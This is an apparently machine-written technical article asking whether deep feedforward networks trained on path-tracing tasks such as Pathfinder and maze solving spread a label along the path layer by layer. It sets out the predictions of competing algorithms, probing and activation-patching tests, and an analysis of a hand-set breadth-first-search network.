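# Whether deep feedforward networks trained on path tracing spread a label along the path layer by layer

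## Path tracing, label spreading and recurrence laid out in depth

Path tracing is the task of deciding which points in an image are connected by a curve or corridor, or of marking the route between two of them. People do it when they follow a line on a subway map or find their way through a printed maze. Artificial neural networks can also learn to do it. One fairly obvious procedure they could learn is label spreading, which marks the starting point, passes the mark to the neighbouring piece of path, and repeats until the mark covers everything it can reach. This procedure suits a recurrent network, which applies one operation over and over.

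Many networks trained on images are feedforward, meaning that the image passes through a fixed series of layers, with no loops, to produce an answer. Such a network could still spread a label along a path if each layer carried the label one step further. It could also solve the task in another way, such as by joining many pieces of path at once or by exploiting a statistical regularity in the training images that happens to go with the right answer. Which of these it does is of interest partly because some theories tie perceptual grouping, and in some cases consciousness, to recurrent processing.

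### Three tasks

Pathfinder is a yes-or-no test of whether two white circles lie on the same dashed contour. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) adapted it from a cognitive psychology experiment in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*. Each image is 150 pixels square and contains two curved main paths made of short dashes, along with several distractor paths a third as long. The circles sit at the two ends of one main path in positive examples, and one sits on each of the two main paths in negative examples. Paths have 6, 9 or 14 dashes depending on the version, and the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with the number of dashes, so storing a template for every shape is impractical. The curves also have no overall form to recognise, and roughly the only sign that dashes belong to the same path is that each one continues the one before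 it.

A network that only has to answer yes or no does not have to mark the path anywhere. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) therefore used a variant that requires the network to label every pixel of the target contour, partly to make its intermediate states easier to interpret.

The cluttered ABC task, or cABC, applies the same question to different images. In *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) drew two letters so close that they often overlap and placed two markers on them. The network must decide whether both markers are on the same letter. The researchers also rotated, stretched and warped the letters and redrew them in coarse blocks, which leaves few clean local cues. Simple label spreading fails on these images because a label that starts on one letter leaks into the other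 where their strokes cross. Once it covers both letters, the answer is always "same". A network needs some information about letter shapes to keep the letters apart. To check that overlap caused the difficulty, Kim and colleagues made two easier versions, one in which the letters never touch and one in which they differ in brightness. Every network they tried handled both.

Maze solving requires a more detailed output. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses mazes drawn as colour images, with white corridors, black walls, a green square at the start and a red one at the end. The dataset has 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes, 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13. The network must output a map with a 1 at every pixel on the best route and a 0 everywhere else, and a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right. To generate a maze, a program starts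 in one cell, removes the wall to a random unvisited neighbour, moves there and repeats, backing up whenever it gets stuck. Because it removes a wall only to enter a new cell, the corridors never form a loop, and exactly one route connects any two cells.

In Pathfinder, a network that spreads a label only has to check whether the label reaches the second dot. In these mazes, the start connects to every cell, so the label always reaches the red square and has also filled every dead end by the time it stops spreading. The network then needs a further operation to pick out the route from the labelled cells.

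### Label spreading in the study of vision

The idea of label spreading is older than the networks. *Visual Routines* (Ullman, 1983) proposed that people judge spatial relations by running short sequences of basic operations over an early representation of the image. The candidate operations included tracing a boundary, marking a location, and "bounded activation", in which activity spreads outward from a point until it meets a boundary.

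Ullman (1996), in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines*, described a mechanism that needs only local operations. One grid has a unit for each location, and a second grid records where the boundaries are. A unit turns on if any of its neighbours is on and the second grid has no boundary at its location. Activity that starts at a single unit therefore fills the surrounding region up to the contour that encloses it. To follow a curve, a unit instead turns on if a neighbour is on and its own location lies on the curve. After t steps, the label covers exactly those points whose path distance from the start is at most t, where path distance is the number of steps between two points along the curve. Straight-line distance across the image has no effect.

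In 1986, Ullman, Jolicoeur and Mackay ran an experiment that separated the effects of these two distances in people. Each display had two curves. One X lay on a curve at the point where the participant was looking, and a second X always lay 1.8 degrees of visual angle away in a straight line, on either the same curve or the other one. The length of curve between the X's varied in increments of 2.2 degrees, and the time people took to decide that both were on one curve rose roughly linearly with it. The display lasted 250 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to follow the curve, so any tracing they did was internal. Participants did not notice the tracing, and most reported that they simply saw the answer.

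In a variation on this experiment, the two curves had different colours, and the effect of distance almost disappeared. The task looked the same, but people could now solve it by comparing the colours at the two X's, and they did so without deliberately planning to. This result is a reason for caution when inferring a network's strategy from its task.

Brain recordings fit the idea of a spreading label fairly well, with a raised firing rate as the label. Each neuron in the visual cortex has a receptive field, the part of the visual field that can influence it. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) reviews evidence from monkeys and people that neurons whose receptive fields lie on the traced curve fire more strongly than those whose receptive fields lie on a distractor. This extra activity is absent from the first response to the image and appears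 later for neurons farther along the curve from where tracing begins.

The label does not spread at a constant speed. Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema (2014), in *A Growth-Cone Model for the Spread of Object-Based Attention during Contour Grouping*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys that were tracing one curve and ignoring another. The enhancement spread slowly where the curves were close together and faster where they were far apart. In some displays, the target curve came near the distractor at a bottleneck. Narrowing the gap there delayed the enhancement only for the parts of the curve beyond it, as expected if the label had to pass through the gap to reach them. In experiments, people also trace more slowly near clutter and on sharp bends. Doubling the size of the whole display leaves their tracing time essentially unchanged, whereas a process that advanced across the image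 in steps of fixed size would take twice as long.

Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema favour an explanation based on the size of receptive fields, which increases from lower to higher areas of the visual cortex. A step from one neuron to its neighbour therefore covers more of the image in a higher area. But a receptive field that takes in both curves cannot keep them apart, and a label that spread at that scale would spill onto the distractor. So the label should advance fastest in the area with the largest receptive fields that don't touch the other curve. They put the pace at about 50 milliseconds per receptive field. On this account, each step takes about the same time but varies in length.

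The same pattern shows up for solid shapes. In *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, people's reaction times implied that attention spreads fastest over large uniform areas and slows down in places that need finer processing. Mollard and colleagues then built a recurrent network with four spatial scales, each three times coarser than the last. They trained it on curves of up to 7 pixels, and it then traced 30-pixel curves without error. On solid shapes, the number of steps it took explained 55% of the variance in human reaction times, and noise in the data limits any model to 67%. Versions with two or three scales did significantly worse. Because the researchers designed the network to select a scale and spread activity at it, its success shows that the mechanism can work and matches human timing, but is weaker evidence that the brain uses this particular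 circuit.

If a label advances unevenly along a curve in an artificial network, that isn't evidence against label spreading, because the step size can depend on how crowded the image is. Suppose a curve 27 pixels long runs alone through an image. Spreading the label one pixel at a time takes 27 steps, and spreading it nine pixels at a time takes three. If a second curve runs close to the middle third, the label might take one nine-pixel step, nine one-pixel steps and another nine-pixel step, for a total of 11.

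### Layers, loops and receptive fields

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations whose parameters, the weights, are set by training.

In a feedforward network with p layers, the first layer operates on the image, the second on the output of the first, and so on up to layer p. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs.

Most of these networks are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer computes its value from a small patch of the layer before it, often 3×3, and the layer applies the same filter at every position. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence it. With 3×3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two, and 2L + 1 after L layers, so information moves at most one pixel per layer in any direction. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the receptive field covers one of their small mazes after eight such layers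 and a large one after 12.

These figures are a minimum, and for label spreading they can be far too low. The receptive field is measured in straight-line distance, but a corridor can double back on itself many times. A folded corridor 40 pixels long can fit in a square 13 pixels wide. After 12 layers, a unit's activation can depend on every pixel of that square, but a label that moves one pixel per layer needs 40 layers to reach the end of the corridor. A network that solves such a maze in fewer layers cannot be spreading the label one pixel per layer.

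A residual network adds the input of each layer, or of each small block of layers, back to its output. If h_t stands for the activations after block t, and K_t for the operation that the block performs, then

h_t = K_t(h_(t-1)) + h_(t-1).

The block only has to supply a change, and whatever it does not change persists. This suits label spreading, because the existing label stays in place and each block only has to extend it.

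A recurrent network applies the same operation repeatedly, using each result as the next input. A stack of layers can do the same through weight sharing, which here means using the same parameters at several layers. (The term can also mean reusing a filter across positions in an image, as convolutional networks do.) To compare recurrent and feedforward networks, Schwarzschild and colleagues use effective depth, the number of layers applied in sequence, counting a reused layer each time it runs. A network with four ordinary layers and one recurrent layer that runs three times has an effective depth of seven.

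Recurrent networks trained on Pathfinder do seem to spread labels. Linsley and colleagues found in 2018 that their single recurrent layer needed at least 4 steps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 steps for 9 dashes and 8 steps for 14. Its filters were 15 pixels wide, so each step could reach seven pixels in every direction, which may be why it needed fewer steps than there were dashes. Kim and colleagues plotted how a similar network's activity changed from step to step and saw the network group segments of the target path one after another while suppressing the clutter.

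### Unrolling the loop

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out how little separates a recurrent network from a deep residual one. Consider a recurrent network whose state changes according to

h_t = K(h_(t-1)) + h_(t-1),

where h_0 is the input and K is some nonlinear operation, the same at every step. Run it for three steps:

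h_1 = K(h_0) + h_0

h_2 = K(h_1) + h_1

h_3 = K(h_2) + h_2

We can also read the three lines as three layers stacked on top of one another. Each layer computes K and adds its own input, so the stack is a three-layer residual network whose layers all have the same weights. In general, T steps of the recurrent network perform the same arithmetic as T layers of the residual network with shared weights, so such a stack is an unrolled recurrence.

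The equality assumes that the image enters only at the start. Many recurrent vision networks, including those of Linsley and colleagues, receive the image again at every step. A residual stack can also reproduce these networks if part of its activations holds an unchanged copy of the image.

Label spreading fits this form without trouble. Give each location two numbers: c, which is 1 on the path and 0 off it, and a, which is 1 where the label has arrived and 0 elsewhere. Let s be the number of neighbours that already carry the label. At every location K leaves c alone and adds to a the quantity

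max(0, min(s, 1) + c − a − 1).

This equals 1 if the location is on the path, has no label yet and has at least one labelled neighbour, and 0 otherwise. Two convolutional layers with the usual rectification, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute it. In a stack of T copies of this block, the last one outputs a label on every point within path distance T of the start.

A deep feedforward network can therefore spread a label layer by layer, but the equality does not show that a trained one does. An ordinary residual network has separate weights in every layer, K_1 to K_T, instead of a single K. Making them all equal recovers the recurrent network, but this is one of a vast number of possible settings, and ordinary training does not require it. A trained network might instead detect dashes in its early layers, join short pieces into longer ones in its middle layers, and compare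 the two ends in its last layers.

Liao and Poggio also conjectured that very deep residual networks work well because they efficiently model recurrent computations. Their evidence is that sharing weights across layers preserved most of the accuracy on image classification with far fewer parameters (about 187,000 instead of 778,000 in one comparison). This shows that a recurrent network can classify images well enough. It is much weaker evidence about what networks with separate weights compute, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by different means, and image classification involves no path to follow.

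Recurrent and feedforward networks sometimes perform differently on path tracing. Linsley and colleagues in 2020 compared a six-step recurrent network with a copy that had separate weights at each step. On 14-dash contours, the recurrent network scored 0.98 for overlap with the correct pixels and the copy scored 0.78, even though the copy had three times as many parameters and could in principle have reproduced the recurrent solution exactly. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks trained on small mazes did better on larger ones than feedforward networks of the same effective depth. Training with separate weights evidently does not always produce the recurrent solution. But either a poor version of label spreading or a different algorithm would lead to lower scores, so the scores alone don't establish what the layers are doing.

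## What each candidate algorithm predicts for successive layers

Test scores cannot settle which method a network uses, so the evidence has to come from the activations of its layers. The statement that a network "spreads a label layer by layer" combines three claims that people often conflate. The claim of order is that the label becomes readable at earlier layers for points closer along the path to where it starts. The claim of cause is that the label at one point produces the label at the next. The claim of repetition is that every layer performs the same operation.

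One of these three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the network computes at each location, directly from the surrounding image, whether a corridor connects it to the start. Distant locations need a larger view and therefore more layers, so they are marked later, but no location passes a mark to its neighbour. Or suppose that layer 6 extends the mark only along horizontal corridors and layer 7 only along vertical ones. Each mark then causes the next, but the layers perform different operations. A network that uses the maze-solving method called dead-end filling can repeat one operation at every layer, but no mark spreads from the start. The network is an unrolled recurrence that spreads a label only if all three claims are true.

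### The arrival layer of one cell

The arrival layer of a location is the first layer at which its activations show that it belongs to the marked path. For example, a cell might be 24 steps from the start along a folded corridor but only 4 cells away in a straight line. In a network with one 3×3 convolution per layer, the start enters this cell's receptive field at layer 4 and can influence it from then on. Establishing that the corridor connects the two also requires the receptive field to cover the corridor between them, which may take a few more layers if part of the corridor is more than 4 cells away from the cell.

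If the network spreads a label from the start at one step per layer, the label arrives at layer 24. *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (Ringel and de Bem, 2018) gives explicit weights for a convolutional network that does this, which needs as many layers as the shortest path has steps. A trained network could in principle be slightly faster, since a 3×3 filter also covers the diagonal neighbours and the label could cut the corner at each bend.

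If the label spreads from both ends, it reaches cells near the far end at earlier layers. If the corridor continues for 16 steps beyond our cell to a second marked point, the label from that side arrives at layer 16. The arrival layer rises with path distance to 20 in the middle of the corridor, then falls. A network that only has to determine whether the two points are connected could answer from layer 20, when the labels meet, instead of layer 40.

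Training can produce this kind of two-ended spreading, at least in recurrent networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its planned routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) examined the weights of a similar network and found filters that extend a route one square at a time, with separate filters for extending it forward and backward.

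In a maze, "reached from the start" and "on the route" are different labels, because a label spreading from the start also fills the dead ends. Suppose each cell records which neighbour passed it the first label, and a second label follows these records back from the exit once the first has arrived there. If the exit is 40 steps from the start, a route cell 24 steps from the start gets the first label at layer 24 and the second at layer 56, after 40 steps out and 16 back. The second label reaches route cells in reverse order, starting at the exit, so anyone measuring arrival layers in a maze has to specify which label they mean.

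At each layer, dead-end filling deletes every cell that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the exit, until only the route is left. No label travels along the path. A side branch of 7 cells disappears from its tip inwards in 7 layers. If that is the longest branch in the maze, the whole route, including the cell at step 24, stands out at about layer 7. The rule seems easy to learn. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a local rule with 18 parameters on solved mazes, and the learned weights implemented a version of dead-end filling. The method can be recognised by the loops it leaves in place, because every cell of a loop has at least two open neighbours. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, used this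 to identify an approximate form of dead-end filling in a recurrent maze solver.

Path merging is much faster than spreading when paths are long. Each location stores a set of locations it is connected to, at first only its immediate neighbours. At each layer, it adds the set stored at a location on the edge of its own set. Its reach can therefore double with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so it covers 24 steps by layer 5. This requires passing information between distant locations within a single layer, which a 3×3 convolution can't do but a transformer can, through a mechanism called attention that can bring information from any position to any other.

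The figure of layer 5 isn't exact even for transformers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) found path merging in trained transformers, but many of the merges did not join the largest sets available, which would delay the label's arrival. The label could also arrive sooner. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proved that the reach of a simplified transformer can triple at each layer, which covers 27 steps by layer 3. The label probably can't spread much faster than that. Assuming a conjecture about parallel computation, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proved that a transformer of limited width needs a number of layers that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the distance.

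If the network uses a shortcut that never represents the path, there is no arrival layer. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a random graph were connected. The transformers were nearly perfect on new random graphs but failed on almost every graph made of two separate chains. The shortcut here is to count links, since two nodes with many links each are usually connected in a random graph. In such a network, a test for path membership should be no more accurate at late layers than at early ones, even though the final answers are mostly right. Some correct methods also never represent the path. For example, counting how often a straight line from a point crosses a closed curve shows whether the point lies inside it.

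A network can also mix these methods. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, wrote down predictions like the ones above before they examined language models trained to track the order of a few objects through 100 rearrangements. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, one could read off the current order for a share of the sequence that grew linearly with depth. If it merged neighbouring stretches, that share would double with each layer. The models showed the doubling pattern, and Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. But some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is quick and rules out half of the possible orders, and used merging only to choose among the remaining orders. Which version a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training examples, so two path-tracing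 networks of the same design could also differ. Li and colleagues also point out that matching a prediction is necessary for a model to be using an algorithm, but not sufficient.

In a real network, the exact layer at which a label arrives will shift, because the first few layers may only detect walls or dashes and filters may be wider than 3×3. How the arrival layer grows with path distance is more informative. Going from 12 steps to 24 adds twelve layers under one-step spreading but only one under doubling. Going from 2 steps to 4 adds two layers under one-step spreading and one under doubling, a difference that noise could easily hide, so an experiment needs long paths.

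### Path distance and straight-line distance

Label spreading and the growth of receptive fields can look much the same in a layer-by-layer plot of the marked cells. Both can produce a front that moves steadily away from the start.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence is greatest at the centre of the receptive field and falls off roughly as a Gaussian, or bell curve, towards the edges. The receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of that number. They found this in networks with random weights, so it doesn't require training.

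Their formula for the simplest case, a stack of n layers of 3×3 filters with equal weights and no nonlinearity, gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2n/3) cells, which is exactly 4 cells at 24 layers. If the start lies four cells to the left of our cell, its influence is about 5% of the central pixel's at layer 4 and about 60% at layer 24. A measurement that needs a fairly strong signal could therefore detect the start at around layer 24, as label spreading predicts, even though the network was never trained on mazes and has no mechanism for following a path.

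Varying path distance and straight-line distance separately distinguishes these explanations. The rows below give arrival layers for three cells. The top row shows the layer at which the start enters the receptive field of a network with 3×3 filters. The predictions for path merging again assume unrestricted connections.

| | 24 steps along a folded corridor, 4 cells away | 24 steps along a straight corridor, 24 cells away | 4 steps along a straight corridor, 4 cells away |
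|---|---|---|---|
| Start enters the receptive field | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Spreading from the start | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Spreading from both ends of a 40-step corridor | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Dead-end filling, longest branch 7 cells | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Path merging by doubling | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Shortcut | none | none | none |

In a straight corridor, spreading from the start and the growth of the receptive field predict that the label reaches a given point at the same layer. Their predictions differ only when the corridor is folded. In randomly generated mazes and contours, points that are far apart along the path also tend to be far apart in the image, so an average over such images mostly reflects cases where the two predictions are similar. Ullman, Jolicoeur and Mackay's experiment with people avoided this problem by varying only the path distance. The same design works for networks, as does keeping the path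 distance fixed and varying how tightly the corridor is folded.

In the middle column, dead-end filling makes the cell's membership of the route readable at layer 7, although the start is still far outside the cell's receptive field. By then all the dead ends have been filled, so a cell that is still open must be on the route. If membership is readable before the start enters the receptive field, that is a sign that the network computes it from something other than the start.

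### Reading the mark at every layer

Researchers usually measure arrival layers with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations. They train the same kind of probe at every layer, on the same images, to predict from a location's activations alone whether that location is on the marked path. Repeating this on an untrained network with random weights shows how much the image, the probe and the growing receptive field contribute without any learned algorithm.

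If arrival layers increase with path distance at a fixed straight-line distance, and do so only in the trained network, that is good evidence that the label spreads in order along the path. It doesn't show that the network relies on this spread to produce its answer, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. The untrained network is also an imperfect control. Luo and colleagues found that the region of substantial influence grows during training, so the label may spread faster in a trained network than in an untrained one for reasons unrelated to paths.

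The probe may also do the tracing itself. An early layer can contain little more than a copy of the image, but a powerful enough probe that sees the entire image could learn to follow corridors from that copy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this problem in a language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech, and then to predict random labels that the probes could only memorise, as a control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its success on the real task is better evidence about the model.

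The comparison of two layers raises a particular concern for arrival layers. Accuracy was slightly higher at the language model's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the margin over the control task was larger at the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A reader who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the information was clearer at the first layer.

For path tracing, the control should measure what a probe can learn from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for chains of reasoning by giving all states at the same place in the chain the same random label. The equivalent here would be to give all cells at the same offset from the start the same random label. One problem with control tasks is that the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*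 (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one.

Bush and colleagues used two simpler safeguards with the Sokoban network. They compared probes that read a single square with probes that read a 3×3 patch, and they trained the same probes on the raw board. The larger patch helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the network's activations. This suggests the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square, so the probe did not have to assemble it.

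A negative result is harder to interpret because it only shows that a linear classifier could not find the mark where the researcher looked. The network might store the mark in a nonlinear form or at a different location. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer kept pieces of path at input positions that had no useful content of their own, such as commas.

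### Cutting the path

Cutting the path shows whether a network depends on it. Suppose the researcher puts a wall at step 10 of the folded corridor. If the network spreads a label from the start, the label still reaches the cells up to step 9 but never reaches those beyond the wall. If it also spreads one from the far end, that label covers the cells beyond the wall. If the network fills dead ends instead, the wall turns both halves of the corridor into dead ends, so deletion starts at the cut and runs in both directions. It reaches the cell next to the start at layer 9 and the cell at step 24 at layer 14, and the whole route disappears.

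Every correct algorithm changes its final answer when the only connection between the marked points is cut, so a changed answer doesn't distinguish between the algorithms. Only the pattern across cells and layers can do that. A changed answer does rule out some shortcuts, but not counting line ends. Cutting a contour creates two new line ends, and a network that counts them would respond. Cutting a distractor in the same way controls for this, because it adds the same number of line ends without separating the marked points, so the answer should stay the same.

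If the answer does not change after a cut, the network may be using a shortcut, or the cut may be too small. A network trained on Pathfinder has to bridge the gaps between dashes, so the researcher should remove at least a whole dash. Maze solvers are trained only on mazes that have a solution, and they may behave differently on a maze without one. Opening a wall elsewhere to create a detour keeps the maze solvable after the cut.

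### Planting a false mark

Testing cause requires changing the activations. Activation patching does this by replacing activations in one run of a network with those from another. Here, the researcher picks a corridor with no connection to the start, overwrites the activations at one of its cells after, for example, layer 8 with those of a marked cell from another image, and then applies the probes to the later layers. If the network spreads labels, the false mark reaches the neighbouring cells at layer 9 and cells six steps away at layer 14, following the corridor around bends. If the network merges paths, the mark can jump directly to distant cells that merge with the patched one, and if it fills dead ends, the mark does not spread.

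If a researcher erases a real label, any labelled neighbour can restore it under the update rule given earlier for residual networks. Suppose the label reaches step 12 at layer 12 and the researcher erases it there immediately. At layer 13, step 11 restores it, and the label reaches every later step one layer late. A network with enough spare layers will still give the right answer, so an unchanged answer is not evidence against spreading. To stop the label from spreading, the researcher has to erase it again after every layer.

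Bush and colleagues ran a related experiment on the Sokoban network. In 200 levels built for the test, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route and would normally take the short one. The researchers used directions in activation space that their probes had learned to mark squares on the short route as places the agent would never enter, and the start of the long route as its next move. The agent then took the long route and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect 28% to 34% of the time. This is strong evidence that the marks guide the agent's moves, but weaker evidence that one mark produces the next, because the researchers reapplied their changes at successive moves and mainly measured behaviour.

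When a patch has no effect, the problem may be the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for Sokoban gave weight to activations that merely correlate with the plan. They redirected the agent in 21% of cases by changing activations along a probe's direction for the agent's movement, and in 53% by changing the channels they had identified by inspection.

A patch can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Activations copied from another image carry information about that image's walls as well as the mark, and this can disturb nearby cells at later layers. Copying activations from an unmarked cell in the same image measures this disturbance. A second check is to look at a cell just across a wall from the patch. A general disturbance would reach that cell at the next layer, but a spreading label would take more layers because it would have to travel around the wall.

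### Replacing the layers with one repeated layer

We can test for repetition by replacing a run of layers in a trained network with a single layer applied the same number of times, then checking whether the activations and answers stay the same. The first and last layers can stay as they are, since the first has to convert pixels into marks and the last has to convert marks into an answer. Training a network with shared weights from the outset, as Liao and Poggio did, does not examine separately trained layers.

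The simplest replacement for a layer is a copy of another layer from the same network. If the network still works, its layers must be doing very similar things. If it fails, they may still be doing the same thing in different channels. For example, layer 10 might read the mark from one channel and write it to a second, which layer 11 reads. Replacing layer 11 with a copy of layer 10 would then lose the mark, because the copy would read the first channel instead of the second.

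Training a new layer to stand in for the whole run avoids this problem but makes it too easy to succeed. A new layer trained only on the final answers can learn a method of its own, so it should also have to reproduce the activations after each of the original layers. To be convincing, it should also be no larger than one of the layers it replaces, because a large enough layer could imitate any stack of layers by containing all the original operations side by side, plus a counter that selects a different one on each pass.

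Even then, the repeated operation need not be label spreading. Dead-end filling also repeats one operation, and path merging can too, as in the construction Ye and colleagues use for their proof, where the attention weights are the identity matrix at every layer. Running the replacement layer for extra passes can help distinguish these algorithms. If the layer spreads a label, each additional pass should extend the label by one step, and 40 passes should be enough for a path of 40 steps, whereas if it merges paths, a single additional pass could double the reach.

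## A maze classifier whose layers carry out breadth-first search

Ringel and de Bem set the weights of a deep feedforward network by hand so that it spreads a label through a maze one step per layer, then tried to reach similar weights by training. The procedure is breadth-first search, which visits every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on. The network can be read without a probe because each layer outputs one number per cell, and in the hand-set version that number is the label.

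### The maze and the layer rule

Each maze is an L × L grid in which each cell is open with probability 0.593 and is otherwise a wall. A second image, H_0, marks the start with a 2×2 square of ones at a random position and is zero everywhere else. The network must decide whether a path of horizontal and vertical steps through open cells connects the start to a 2×2 square at the centre. The mazes can contain loops and sealed-off regions. As in Pathfinder, a network that spreads a label only has to check whether the label reaches the end point.

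Layer i computes

H_i = σ(K_hot * H_(i-1) + K * I + b).

Here I is the maze image, with 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall, and H_(i-1) is the output of the previous layer. The asterisk stands for convolution. K_hot is a 3×3 filter, K and b are single numbers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A skip connection feeds the maze image into every layer. After the last layer, a linear classifier uses the final activations to label the maze "solvable" or "unsolvable".

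In the hand-set solution, K_hot has the value λ at the cell itself and at its four neighbours, and 0 in the corners. K is 5λ and b is −5.5λ. If s is the sum of the previous layer's activations at a cell and its four neighbours, the rule becomes

H_i = σ(λ(s + 5I − 5.5)).

Ringel and de Bem count a cell as marked if its activation is above 0.9. They checked all 1,024 combinations of marked or unmarked, open or walled cells that the filters can take as input. These combinations fall into three cases. The numbers below use λ = 10.

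At a wall, I is 0 and s cannot exceed 5. The sigmoid's input is therefore at most 10 × (5 − 5.5) = −5, and its output is at most 0.007, so a wall stays unmarked even if every cell around it is marked.

If an open cell and its neighbors are all unmarked, I is 1 and s is close to 0. The input is then about 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5, so the cell stays unmarked.

If an open cell has at least one marked neighbour, s is at least 0.9, so the input is at least 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4, the output is at least 0.98, and the cell becomes marked. By the same calculation, a marked cell stays marked, because s includes the cell itself.

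Applying the rule to a long corridor one cell wide, with a single marked cell at its start, gives these activations:

| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H_1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| H_2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| H_3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.009 |

The mark advances exactly one step per layer. Bends make no difference, because the rule only looks at which neighbours are open and marked.

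### Keeping the unmarked cells unmarked

The last column of the table rises from 0.007 to 0.008 to 0.009 because unmarked cells are never quite at zero and each one receives a little activation from its neighbours. The construction works only if this increase stops.

The worst place is the middle of a large open area, where a cell and its four neighbours all have the same low activation v. The creep stops when the layer returns the value it received, which means

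v = σ(5λv − 0.5λ).

For λ = 10, the resting value is about 0.012. It rises as λ falls, reaching about 0.021 at the critical value λ = 9.727. For smaller λ there is no low resting value, and in a large enough open area the activations keep growing until the cells switch on by themselves.

The main text of the paper prints this equation without the second λ, as v = σ(5v − 0.5λ), which seems to be a misprint. That version has three solutions only when λ is between about 4.7 and 5.3, and it has one at 9.727. The version in an appendix includes the second λ and gives the published critical value. The main text also fixes λ at its critical value in K and b but leaves it free in K_hot. Raising λ in K_hot alone makes the unmarked cells less stable, so K, b and K_hot must all use the same λ, as they do in the appendix.

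Ringel and de Bem also tested the network with λ set 0.227 below the critical value. The mark spread correctly up to layer 19. At layer 20, a faint activation appeared in a large open area that the mark had not reached. It saturated within three layers and then spread through the connected open cells just as the real mark did. This is close to the experiment of planting a false mark, and the result matches what label spreading predicts, although this network was designed to spread labels.

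Such false marks quickly become rare as λ approaches the critical value from below. Their density is proportional to e^(−1.7/δ), where δ is the shortfall. This factor is about 0.0006 for δ = 0.227 and 0.00000004 for δ = 0.1. False marks occur only in large open rooms, because walls contribute almost nothing to s, and such rooms are rare in random mazes. A network with slightly weak weights could therefore get every maze in a finite training set right and still fail, with high confidence, on a new maze with a bigger room.

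### How many layers the search needs

With the hand-set weights, a network of n layers labels every unsolvable maze correctly, but it labels a solvable maze correctly only if the shortest path has at most n steps. To classify every maze correctly, the network therefore needs as many layers as the shortest path has steps in the worst case. A corridor that spirals in to the centre, with a wall between successive turns, fills about half of an L × L grid, which is roughly 128 steps for L = 16 and 512 for L = 32. The required depth therefore grows in proportion to L².

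Random mazes rarely look like that. Ringel and de Bem set the proportion of open cells at the percolation threshold, the density at which a connected region first stretches across an arbitrarily large grid. The chance that two points are connected falls exponentially with distance below the threshold and levels off above it. The typical difficulty of the problem keeps growing with the size of the maze only at the threshold.

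Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Shortest-Path Fractal Dimension for Percolation in Two and Three Dimensions*, simulated clusters growing outward from a seed and found that, in two dimensions, the length of the shortest paths there increases as straight-line distance to the power 1.1308. Because some paths are much longer than the typical one, Ringel and de Bem allow a slightly higher power and suggest a depth of about L^1.2, which gives 28 layers for L = 16 and 64 for L = 32. These figures are rough because a scaling law leaves out the constant factor.

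Because the exponent is so close to 1, doubling the straight-line distance multiplies the typical path distance by only about 2.2. Averages over these mazes are therefore a particularly poor way to separate the effects of the two distances.

### What training found

Ringel and de Bem trained networks with 16 layers on 16×16 mazes and with 32 layers on 32×32 mazes, which is fewer layers than they estimated were needed. This may matter less than it seems, because the end point is at the centre. The start is therefore seldom much more than half the maze's width away, and many of the shortest paths would fit within the network's depth.

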